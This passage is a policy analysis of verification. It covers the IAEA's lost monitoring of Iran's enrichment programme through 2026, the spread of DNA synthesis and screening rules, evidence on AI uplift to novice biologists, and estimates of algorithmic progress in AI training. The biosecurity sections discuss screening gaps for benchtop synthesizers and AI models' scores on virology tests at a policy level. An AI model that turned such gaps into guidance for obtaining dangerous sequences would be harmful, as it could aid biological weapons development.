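For more than four years, inspectors continued to visit the known plants but could no longer check whether Iran was equipping other plants. By November 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) had concluded in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors were less able to detect Iran moving assets to undeclared facilities.

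The agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of how much material and equipment there is and where it has been. It does not expect to recover this record for centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water or ore concentrate. If inspectors return to the workshops, they can count the machines there but will not know how many Iran made in the meantime, so they cannot tell whether any are missing. By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three known enrichment plants. A few per cent more, made and stored elsewhere, would equip a small plant. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran made and stored these extra machines, but the agency no longer has the records that could rule it out.

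### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The Board said Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. That day Iran informed the agency in writing that it intended to establish a fourth enrichment plant, at a nuclear fuel company's site in Isfahan, and that design information was available there. The agency replied at once that its inspectors would come the next day.

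The agency cancelled the visit because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

Some inspections resumed in late August 2025, when inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In September, the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for the remaining inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran. Even so, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records that inspectors had by then visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an early construction site with no nuclear material. Iran had not given them access to any of the bombed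 sites or to the new plant at Isfahan.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all its verification work there. It did not resume any until 1 June, when inspectors returned to Bushehr for three days, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) called the situation in June a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring".

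In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the agency expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans for any, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster.

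By November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, whether it contained nuclear material, or what state it was in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes these statements from a confidential agency report of 13 November. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was targeted in the 2025 bombing. The Institute for Science and International Security had reached the same view a year earlier. Iran has told the agency that the plant was attacked, but the agency cannot confirm this without seeing it.

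Satellite images have helped only a little. In February 2026 the agency noticed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, but without access to the sites it could not tell what the activity at any of the three was for.

Iran's enriched uranium is unaccounted for too. The IAEA estimates that in June 2025 the stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, and it has been unable to verify this material since. The agency aims to detect a significant diversion of such uranium within one month. By November 2026 it had gone seventeen months without verifying the material, and its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In early December Eslami said that no IAEA inspectors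 were in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks (PressTV, 2026, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*). He added that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged installations.

### Small plants or bad politics

Iran's centrifuge work has been hard to detect. Iran developed centrifuges for about 17 years before the world heard about Natanz, and worked on Fordow for several years before admitting that it existed. The Isfahan plant is the most striking example, because Iran declared it and the agency still cannot locate it. K-25 was so large that its location would not have been in doubt. Some government may know more about the Isfahan plant than the agency does, and Iran may never have finished it.

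Natanz and Fordow, however, were both discovered before Iran had finished building them. Intelligence services, unlike inspectors, do not need a country's permission to look, and Iran Watch thinks the strikes of June 2025 proved that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated Iran's nuclear programme. But this record makes detection look more reliable than it is, because it includes only the plants that somebody found. North Korea, for example, had already finished an enrichment hall when it showed it to visiting American scientists in 2010.

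The other explanation is that verification worked until governments took away inspectors' access and their ability to follow the supplies. The dates fit this explanation well, since the losses followed the American withdrawal of 2018, Iran's decisions of 2019, 2021 and 2022, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026. The governments blame each other, but none of them blames the size of the plants. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), Iran's envoy to the agency attributed the situation to the American and Israeli attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November 2026, and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the bombed sites.

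Politics probably explains more of what happened, but the case that verification had worked until then is weaker than it looks. Inspectors could track the supplies for only about five years, from January 2016 to February 2021, which is a short test of whether tracking them could catch a determined violator. The agency's questions about undeclared locations also remained unresolved, even though its inspectors visited declared plants until the day before the bombing.

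The plants' small size did make the political failure much more damaging. If a country expels inspectors from a huge diffusion plant, other governments can still see the plant and estimate how much power it uses. When Iran shut inspectors out, satellites could show bomb damage and passing vehicles but not whether anyone was enriching uranium. Monitoring the supplies makes up for some of this while the monitoring lasts, but it requires even more cooperation than inspecting plants, because the country must also give inspectors continuous access to its mines and workshops.

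## DNA synthesis from specialist laboratories to benchtop machines

DNA synthesis means making DNA with a chosen sequence from chemicals, without copying it from a living thing. DNA carries instructions in the order of four chemical units, called bases. It normally has two matching strands, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop medicines, crops and fuels, and almost all of this work is harmless. The worry is that somebody could use it to make a dangerous virus they couldn't otherwise obtain.

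DNA synthesis equipment has shrunk even further than enrichment plants have. In the 1960s, a team of specialist chemists needed years to make one small gene. A machine that makes short pieces of DNA now fits on a laboratory bench, where no satellite or electricity record would reveal it. Governments have therefore relied on the companies that sell DNA to check their customers' identities and orders.

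### Short pieces, genes and whole genomes

A synthesis machine builds a DNA strand one base at a time. Some additions fail, and the failures accumulate as the strand grows. If 99.5% of additions succeed, the share of strands that are still correct after *n* additions is 0.995ⁿ, which is about 37% for 200 bases and less than 1% for 1,000. Manufacturers therefore mostly make short pieces, called oligonucleotides, and join them when a customer wants a longer strand.

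Laboratories routinely buy short pieces of DNA, for example as components of diagnostic tests. A gene is often a thousand base pairs or more, so the supplier has to join many pieces in the right order and discard the faulty copies. A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The smallest viruses have a few thousand base pairs, bacteria usually have millions, and humans have about three billion. To make a bacterium's genome, scientists join gene-sized pieces in several rounds. Getting the finished genome to run a living cell is a research project in itself.

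### From Khorana's gene to a synthetic bacterial genome

In 1970 a 13-author paper from Har Gobind Khorana's group at the University of Wisconsin reported the first synthetic gene, a copy of a yeast gene 77 base pairs long. Other scientists had worked out the sequence only in 1965, so the synthesis took at most about five years. In 1976 the group, by then at MIT, announced a synthetic gene that worked inside a living bacterium.

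Hamilton Smith, Craig Venter and two colleagues reported in 2003 that they had assembled the whole genome of phiX174, a virus that infects only bacteria, in 14 days. The genome has 5,386 base pairs, seventy times as many as Khorana's first gene. But they started from ready-made short pieces of DNA, so the 14 days don't include the chemistry that had occupied Khorana's group. Biologists had also known the virus's sequence since 1977.

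In 2010 Venter's institute announced the first bacterial cell run by a synthetic genome, of about 1.08 million base pairs. The paper reporting it had 24 authors, and the project had taken roughly 15 years and an estimated $40 million. The team bought more than a thousand gene-sized pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier and joined them in stages. One wrong base in an essential gene delayed them by about three months. Even at a dollar per base pair, the DNA would have cost only about $1.1 million, so most of the money must have been spent on working out how to assemble the genome and make it function.

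These projects were all first developments, and the older ones are now cheap to repeat. In January 2026 Elegen, an American DNA supplier, advertised pieces of up to 7,000 base pairs for as little as seven cents per base pair, with delivery in six to eight days. At that rate, DNA as long as the phiX174 genome would cost about $380, and a gene the length of Khorana's would cost about $5 if the company accepted so small an order. Enough DNA for the 2010 genome would cost about $75,000, but the buyer would still have to assemble it and get it to work in a cell.

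### Why prices have stalled

Rob Carlson, an American physicist who studies the biotechnology industry, has published charts of the cost of reading and writing DNA since 2003. The Economist and others call them Carlson curves. A made-to-order gene cost about $10 per base pair around 2000 and well under $1 by 2010. The supplier GenScript gave its 2014 price as $0.34. In *On DNA and Transistors*, Carlson thought this figure was much too high unless GenScript was counting each base pair as two bases, which would make the price $0.17 per base.

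Prices have since fallen more slowly. The price per base dropped by about 21% a year between 2000 and 2014, from $10 to $0.34, and then by about 12% a year to reach Elegen's seven cents in 2026. The second figure probably overstates the recent decline, because Twist Bioscience, another American supplier, was already advertising short gene fragments at about seven cents in the late 2010s. The lowest advertised price has hardly changed since then, although it now buys longer pieces. Many customers pay more. *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, from the European think tank CFG, puts the usual range at €0.10 to €0.30 per base.

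Reading DNA followed a very different course. CFG puts the cost of reading one human genome at €1 million in 2007 and €100 to €200 today, a fall of at least 5,000-fold. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* describes a machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs only about an hour of human work to start a run.

Carlson thinks demand for synthetic DNA is limited in a way that demand for computer chips is not. A chip company has to manufacture every chip it sells. A biotechnology company may order many versions of a gene while it develops a product, but once it has put the final version into an organism, the organism copies the gene as it grows, so the company doesn't need to order more. According to GenScript's figures, the world market for made-to-order genes was $137 million in 2014, of which its own share was $35 million. That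 is too small to pay for the kind of investment that made chips cheap.

Prices are also an unreliable guide to costs. Carlson (2022), in *DNA synthesis cost data*, writes that suppliers have often charged less per base than they spent. So prices may have fallen partly because investors were willing to cover losses, and the technology may have improved less than the price curves suggest. Carlson expects any large new source of demand to come from storing computer data in DNA.

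At these prices, the cost of the DNA is already a minor obstacle to anyone who has everything else a serious project needs. The stall therefore matters less for security than changes in who owns the machines and how much skill they require.

### From in-house chemistry to suppliers and back

Khorana's group had to make its own DNA because nobody sold it. In the early 1980s, a faster chemistry developed largely by Marvin Caruthers, a former member of the group, made automation practical. Companies began selling synthesis machines, and universities installed them for their own researchers. Then central suppliers grew large enough to make DNA more cheaply, and most laboratories switched to ordering it online.

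In DNA synthesis, the technology became available to almost everyone while the equipment became concentrated in a few firms. This happened without government planning, because specialised suppliers could spread the cost of their machines over thousands of customers. It could end if small machines became good enough. Uranium enrichment had no such stage, since governments built their own plants from the start.

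The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, studied that possibility in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac, 2023). NTI reported that the machines then on sale were mainly useful for making short pieces of DNA, and that a new generation would be faster and easier to use. Experts expected benchtop machines to make DNA as long as a gene or longer within about a decade. At the time, nearly all synthetic DNA came from central suppliers that screened their customers. NTI warned that the new machines could disrupt this market and make the technology harder to safeguard.

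The forecast runs to about 2033, so it is too early to judge its accuracy. *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes the machines as increasingly powerful and cites one that laboratories used to make components for diagnostic tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. But central suppliers have improved too. Elegen now sells finished DNA of up to 15,000 base pairs, and a laboratory that can get this by post has less reason to buy a machine. Laboratories are most likely to want one if they cannot wait a week for an order or prefer not to show a supplier their designs.

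### Why suppliers became the checkpoint

Biology has no equivalent of the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created one, saying the protocol would not reliably catch violators and would put companies' secrets at risk. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so even frequent inspections might not reveal what its owner intends.

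Two published experiments drew attention to suppliers of synthetic DNA. In 2002, researchers reported that they had reconstructed poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed policymakers that locking up samples of a virus was no longer enough. The debate that followed led to American screening guidance in 2010. In 2018, a report that horsepox virus had been reconstructed revived the debate and strengthened calls for governments to make screening compulsory.

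Before making anything, a DNA supplier sees the exact sequence, the customer's name and the delivery address, which is much of what a government would want to know. The supplier can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, ask what the customer wants it for, and refuse the order. This check happens before the customer has the material, whereas nuclear inspectors often arrive after a plant has been built. It also causes honest customers little trouble, because most orders raise no concern.

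In 2009, several large suppliers agreed to screen orders voluntarily as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But screening costs money, so companies that do it can lose business to those that don't. Monrad and colleagues (2026) call synthetic DNA an "outstanding" chokepoint in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030 they want more than 80% of companies that sell DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, without making DNA slow or expensive for legitimate buyers.

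A DNA supplier learns each sequence that a customer orders, but the manufacturer of a benchtop machine may learn only that the customer bought one. Checking the buyer once is still useful, as export controls on centrifuge parts are, but it does not show what the buyer will make over the next ten years or who else will use the machine.

Manufacturers can restore much of the screening once done by a few large DNA suppliers by building it into their machines, so that each job needs approval before it runs. Many machines also need regular chemical supplies from the manufacturer, which keeps it in contact with buyers after the sale. Screening of this kind can work even if every laboratory makes its own DNA. But governments then have to make sure that every manufacturer includes a working check, which is harder than dealing with a few large suppliers.

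### The rules in late 2026

In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA synthesis, which it later expanded to cover benchtop machines. The expanded guidance recommended that manufacturers of these machines identify sequences of concern before synthesis and verify their customers. In April 2024 a White House framework made screening a condition of federal funding by requiring researchers with federal life-sciences grants to buy DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed its rules, according to ASPR's government summary, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

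The framework grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline, and in a June 2026 letter the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that over 400 days had passed and that it was still unclear whether a new version existed.

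The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system, which will take full effect in October 2027. Suppliers previously vouched for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now write the screening standards and test the companies and software that do the screening. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

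The new policy puts much heavier duties on the makers of benchtop machines than the 2024 framework did, and it covers the use of a machine as well as its sale. A machine may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Laboratories that break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

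However, the policy applies only to recipients of federal life-sciences research funding. It encourages suppliers to screen all other orders but cannot require it. A later administration could also change the policy without Congress, and NIST's role depends on annual funding. NTI thinks the design is workable and wants Congress to extend it to the whole market.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. Neither this bill nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

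Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed rules for the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping screening. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies across the EU to screen orders for certain high-risk products, verify customers' identities and find out why they need the products. It would also impose screening and reporting duties for benchtop equipment. The Commission argued in the *European Biotech Act* (2025) that different national rules, or none at all, raise companies' costs and weaken prevention. In June 2026 EU ministers agreed their position on an accompanying directive, but the biosecurity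 duties are in the main regulation, which was not yet law.

The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers and manufacturers of benchtop equipment to check sequences and customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but companies that sell only at home would have less reason to follow the rules. Rules that spread this way would also give other governments no right to check what any of these companies do.

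### The argument that DNA is only one input

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two American scholars of biological weapons, argue that this attention to DNA and equipment leaves out the harder part of the problem. They say making a weapon depends mainly on tacit knowledge, much of which is missing from published methods because skilled scientists use it without noticing. A beginner who follows those methods may fail repeatedly and not know why.

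Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) tests the idea against the history of biological weapons programmes. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons over several decades and still had great difficulty moving work from development institutes to factories. Documents were not enough, so experienced staff had to go in person. Iraq's programme and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, achieved much less than expected given their resources. She attributes this largely to poor management and to secrecy, which kept people from sharing what they had learned. Hymans makes a similar case about nuclear programmes.

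Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises American threat assessments for counting materials and technologies while paying little attention to the people who have to use them. She interviewed scientists behind well-known synthesis experiments and found that the experiments' success depended on years of specialised practice in particular laboratories. In 2018 she and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the same argument about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which many commentators had described as easy enough for almost anyone to use.

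If they are right, cheap DNA and benchtop machines have reduced a cost that was never the main barrier. The 2010 bacterial genome fits their argument, because a well-funded team with world-class experience could buy the DNA and still needed years to make the genome work. Even supporters of tighter regulation accept much of this. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* calls the creation of a biological weapon "challenging, complex, and multi-step" and says it requires extensive expertise, whatever the equipment.

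The need for skill cannot protect people indefinitely, though, because manufacturers keep making products that reduce it. Khorana's chemists needed rare skill to make DNA, but today a customer who knows no chemistry can order it by typing in a sequence. The steps after synthesis have changed less, but kits and laboratory robots have made many of them more reliable. Universities also train more biologists every year. The historical programmes are therefore an imperfect guide, because most of them worked with the tools and training of the 1990s or earlier.

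### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

A newer reply is that AI can give beginners the advice an experienced colleague would. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND argue that safety assessments have exaggerated the importance of tacit knowledge, and that people can put much of what matters into words. If so, a language model trained on enough text could pass that knowledge on.

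Written tests support them. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by the non-profit SecureBio and other organisations, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, chosen to be hard to answer by searching the web. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

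Laboratory results have been much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants spent up to eight weeks attempting a series of laboratory tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core series, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

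The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference, 69% to 55% on a routine skill, narrowly missed statistical significance. In a further analysis combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success, made little difference or helped a lot. Only nine people finished the series, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

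This trial is the best evidence so far on the disagreement, and it supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel on one important point. Models that could outscore experts on written questions did not make beginners competent in the laboratory within two months. The participants may have asked poor questions or failed to recognise good advice, and neither problem would show up in a written test of the model alone. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who might use the advice better and have less to learn.

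A complete beginner would probably fail even with the necessary DNA, and a well-run state programme could make its own, so DNA screening does most to stop people who have the skill to use it but no independent source. If AI or better equipment makes that group larger, screening will matter more, and it will have to cover benchtop machines as well as suppliers.

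## Training a model of the same ability with less computing

The price of synthetic DNA has almost stopped falling, but the cost of training an AI model to a given level of ability is still falling quickly. One cause is better chips. The other is *algorithmic progress*, which means improvements in training methods and data that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic progress is harder for an agreement to deal with because inspectors can count chips but not improvements in method.

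### How the two causes combine

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that better hardware cuts the price of each computing operation by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these gains cut the cost of training a model of the same ability by a factor of about 3.9 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $66,000 in two years.

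Pilz and colleagues describe an ImageNet classifier whose training cost fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives long-run rates that can be used to estimate how much hardware and algorithms each contributed. AI hardware doubled its operations per dollar about every two years, a 4-fold gain over the four years. Better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach the same accuracy every nine months, a 40-fold gain. Together, these gains would cut $1,000 to about $6, with the gain from algorithms ten times as large as the gain from hardware. The estimate is closer to the real cost than should be expected, because both rates are averages over ten years or more.

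As the computing needed falls, smaller developers can reproduce what the largest investors achieved first, which is known as the access effect. Heim and Pilz call the interval before a dangerous ability spreads the "critical period", and want governments to use it to prepare defences. The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead, so their newer models could help with defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They may help much less in biotechnology, where attack could be far easier than defence.

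The leaders' spending has grown much faster than everyone else's, which widens their lead. They also keep some of their methods secret, which delays the access effect. Some abilities need little compute from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took the same year. Monitoring only the largest training runs would have missed it.

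### The halving formula

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the compute needed for a fixed ability after *t* months is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *C*₀ is the compute needed at the start and *h* is the halving time in months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated *h* at about eight months for the period from 2012 to 2023.

Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If the computing needed to match a model halves every eight months, matching GPT-3 in 2022 should have taken an eighth as much, or about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP. If each dollar also bought twice as many operations by then, the cost would have fallen to a sixteenth. Mosaic matched GPT-3 for about a tenth of the original price, so this estimate is fairly close but overstates the fall in cost.

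Any error in *h* compounds over time. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, which implies a 3-fold to 28-fold fall after two years and an 11-fold to nearly 800-fold fall after four.

To get their estimate, Ho and Besiroglu's team collected results for about 230 language models and measured how badly each one predicted the next word in standard texts. They assumed that this error, *L*, depends on the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

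*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They also assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text more useful by a constant percentage every year, which has the same effect as increasing *N* and *D*. Fitting the equation to the data gives one percentage for parameters and one for text. Because compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, multiplying the two gains gives the gain in compute.

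One weakness is that the equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the equation can attribute the effect of one to the other. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of these estimates, Anson Ho accepts that this criticism of his own paper, made by Parker Whitfill, is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Using updated data, the survey also gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

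The eight-month figure is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Since then, developers have made large gains in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

### Faster estimates, and a dispute about them

Most newer estimates measure what models can do on tests, and they tend to be higher. Individual tests soon become too easy to be informative, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then related ability to training compute:

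ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers found *k* by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

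That estimate of *k* relies on only twelve models. One Llama family alone gives a 4-fold annual fall, and another gives 20-fold. The researchers put the full range at 1-fold to 50-fold.

A 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty on superintelligence, gives a higher figure. Scher estimated how quickly developers can catch up with an ability that already exists. For each score on an index of ten tests, he found the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to measure how fast the compute needed was falling. It fell about 60-fold a year on average, with more weight given to scores that had better data, and the median was 16-fold.

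A critic replied that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had apparently used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looked like a breakthrough. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

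The critic still had good reasons to doubt the method. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests a lot of noise. Newer models may also do well on familiar tests without being equally good at real work. Many of them also use far more computing on each answer, which the training figures don't include. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

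Scher's figures differ from the 6-fold estimate partly because they include models that developers trained with help from stronger ones, while Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude such models. For verification, Scher's choice makes more sense wherever a violator could get such help, because inspectors care how much compute the violator needs, regardless of the source of the saving.

Similar estimates may not support each other, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that imply halving times of about eight, six and seven and a half months. It argues that two concern the resources needed to train a model and the third concerns the resources needed to run one.

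Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI survey is that the compute needed to train a model of the same ability falls about 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that his guess might change depending on the day. None of the estimates fully accounts for post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

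These estimates all give a single rate for every developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the rate depends heavily on how much compute a developer has. They started from the 2024 paper's estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and tried to identify the improvements that produced it. They trained small language models, removed improvements from them, and measured how much more compute it then took to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for the improvements they did not test still brought the total to less than 100-fold.

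Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes whose benefit depends on scale. In the researchers' comparison, an older design called the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplied the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that total when measured logarithmically.

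For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Its review of past advances found that the most valuable ones, worth 10-fold to 50-fold or more, needed large amounts of compute. In the paper's own experiment, three improvements that also work at small scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold.

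There is little evidence at the scales that matter most. Gundlach and Fogelson's team trained its LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude to the large training runs of 2023. Josephson's team used one small model and relied on the literature to classify most advances.

If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest. This is only partly reassuring for verification, because a single H100 could finish a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a minute, and somebody trying to repeat a recent leading model would be working at a much larger scale, where the gains are still large. But as the compute needed for that ability falls, further algorithmic improvements whose gains depend on scale should each save less. The halving time would then get longer, and the formula with a fixed *h* would overstate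 how small the training run eventually becomes.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next improvement. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against the LSTM, but shows only one 2-fold gain and then no progress when measured against the ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and Fogelson's team concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

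Better data may favour small developers instead. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, although he sees signs that new methods have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by training small models with public methods and public text datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. The newest data and methods together cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

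Patel and Han think their gains from better data might be smaller for large models, which mediocre text doesn't harm much. A small developer can also download a public text collection that others have already cleaned. Data could therefore offset some of the disadvantage that Gundlach and Fogelson's team found. Their experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP and used fairly easy tests, so they don't show how the two effects balance in a leading model.

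The main estimates differ in what they measure as well as in their results:

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability on combined tests, leading models | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with existing test scores | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
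| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Known improvements, extended to large scale | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Public methods and data at small scale | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The lowest estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls come from controlled experiments, which leave out post-training and many other improvements. The highest come from comparing released models, a method that includes every improvement but is also affected by errors in the estimates of compute. A range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year is therefore more defensible than any single figure, and how long an AI agreement could last depends heavily on the actual rate.

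### Whether cheap models catch up

We cannot tell from the falling cost of old abilities how far a small developer will lag behind the leaders. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gap will eventually close. It calls models with a limited budget "meek". In the paper's example, explained in a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), two developers each start with $1,000 to spend on compute. The leader's budget grows 3.6-fold a year, while the meek developer's stays at $1,000.

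Both developers benefit from better hardware and algorithms. Let *C* be each one's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the quality of its methods. Prediction error falls as a power of *C*, so the gap between the two is

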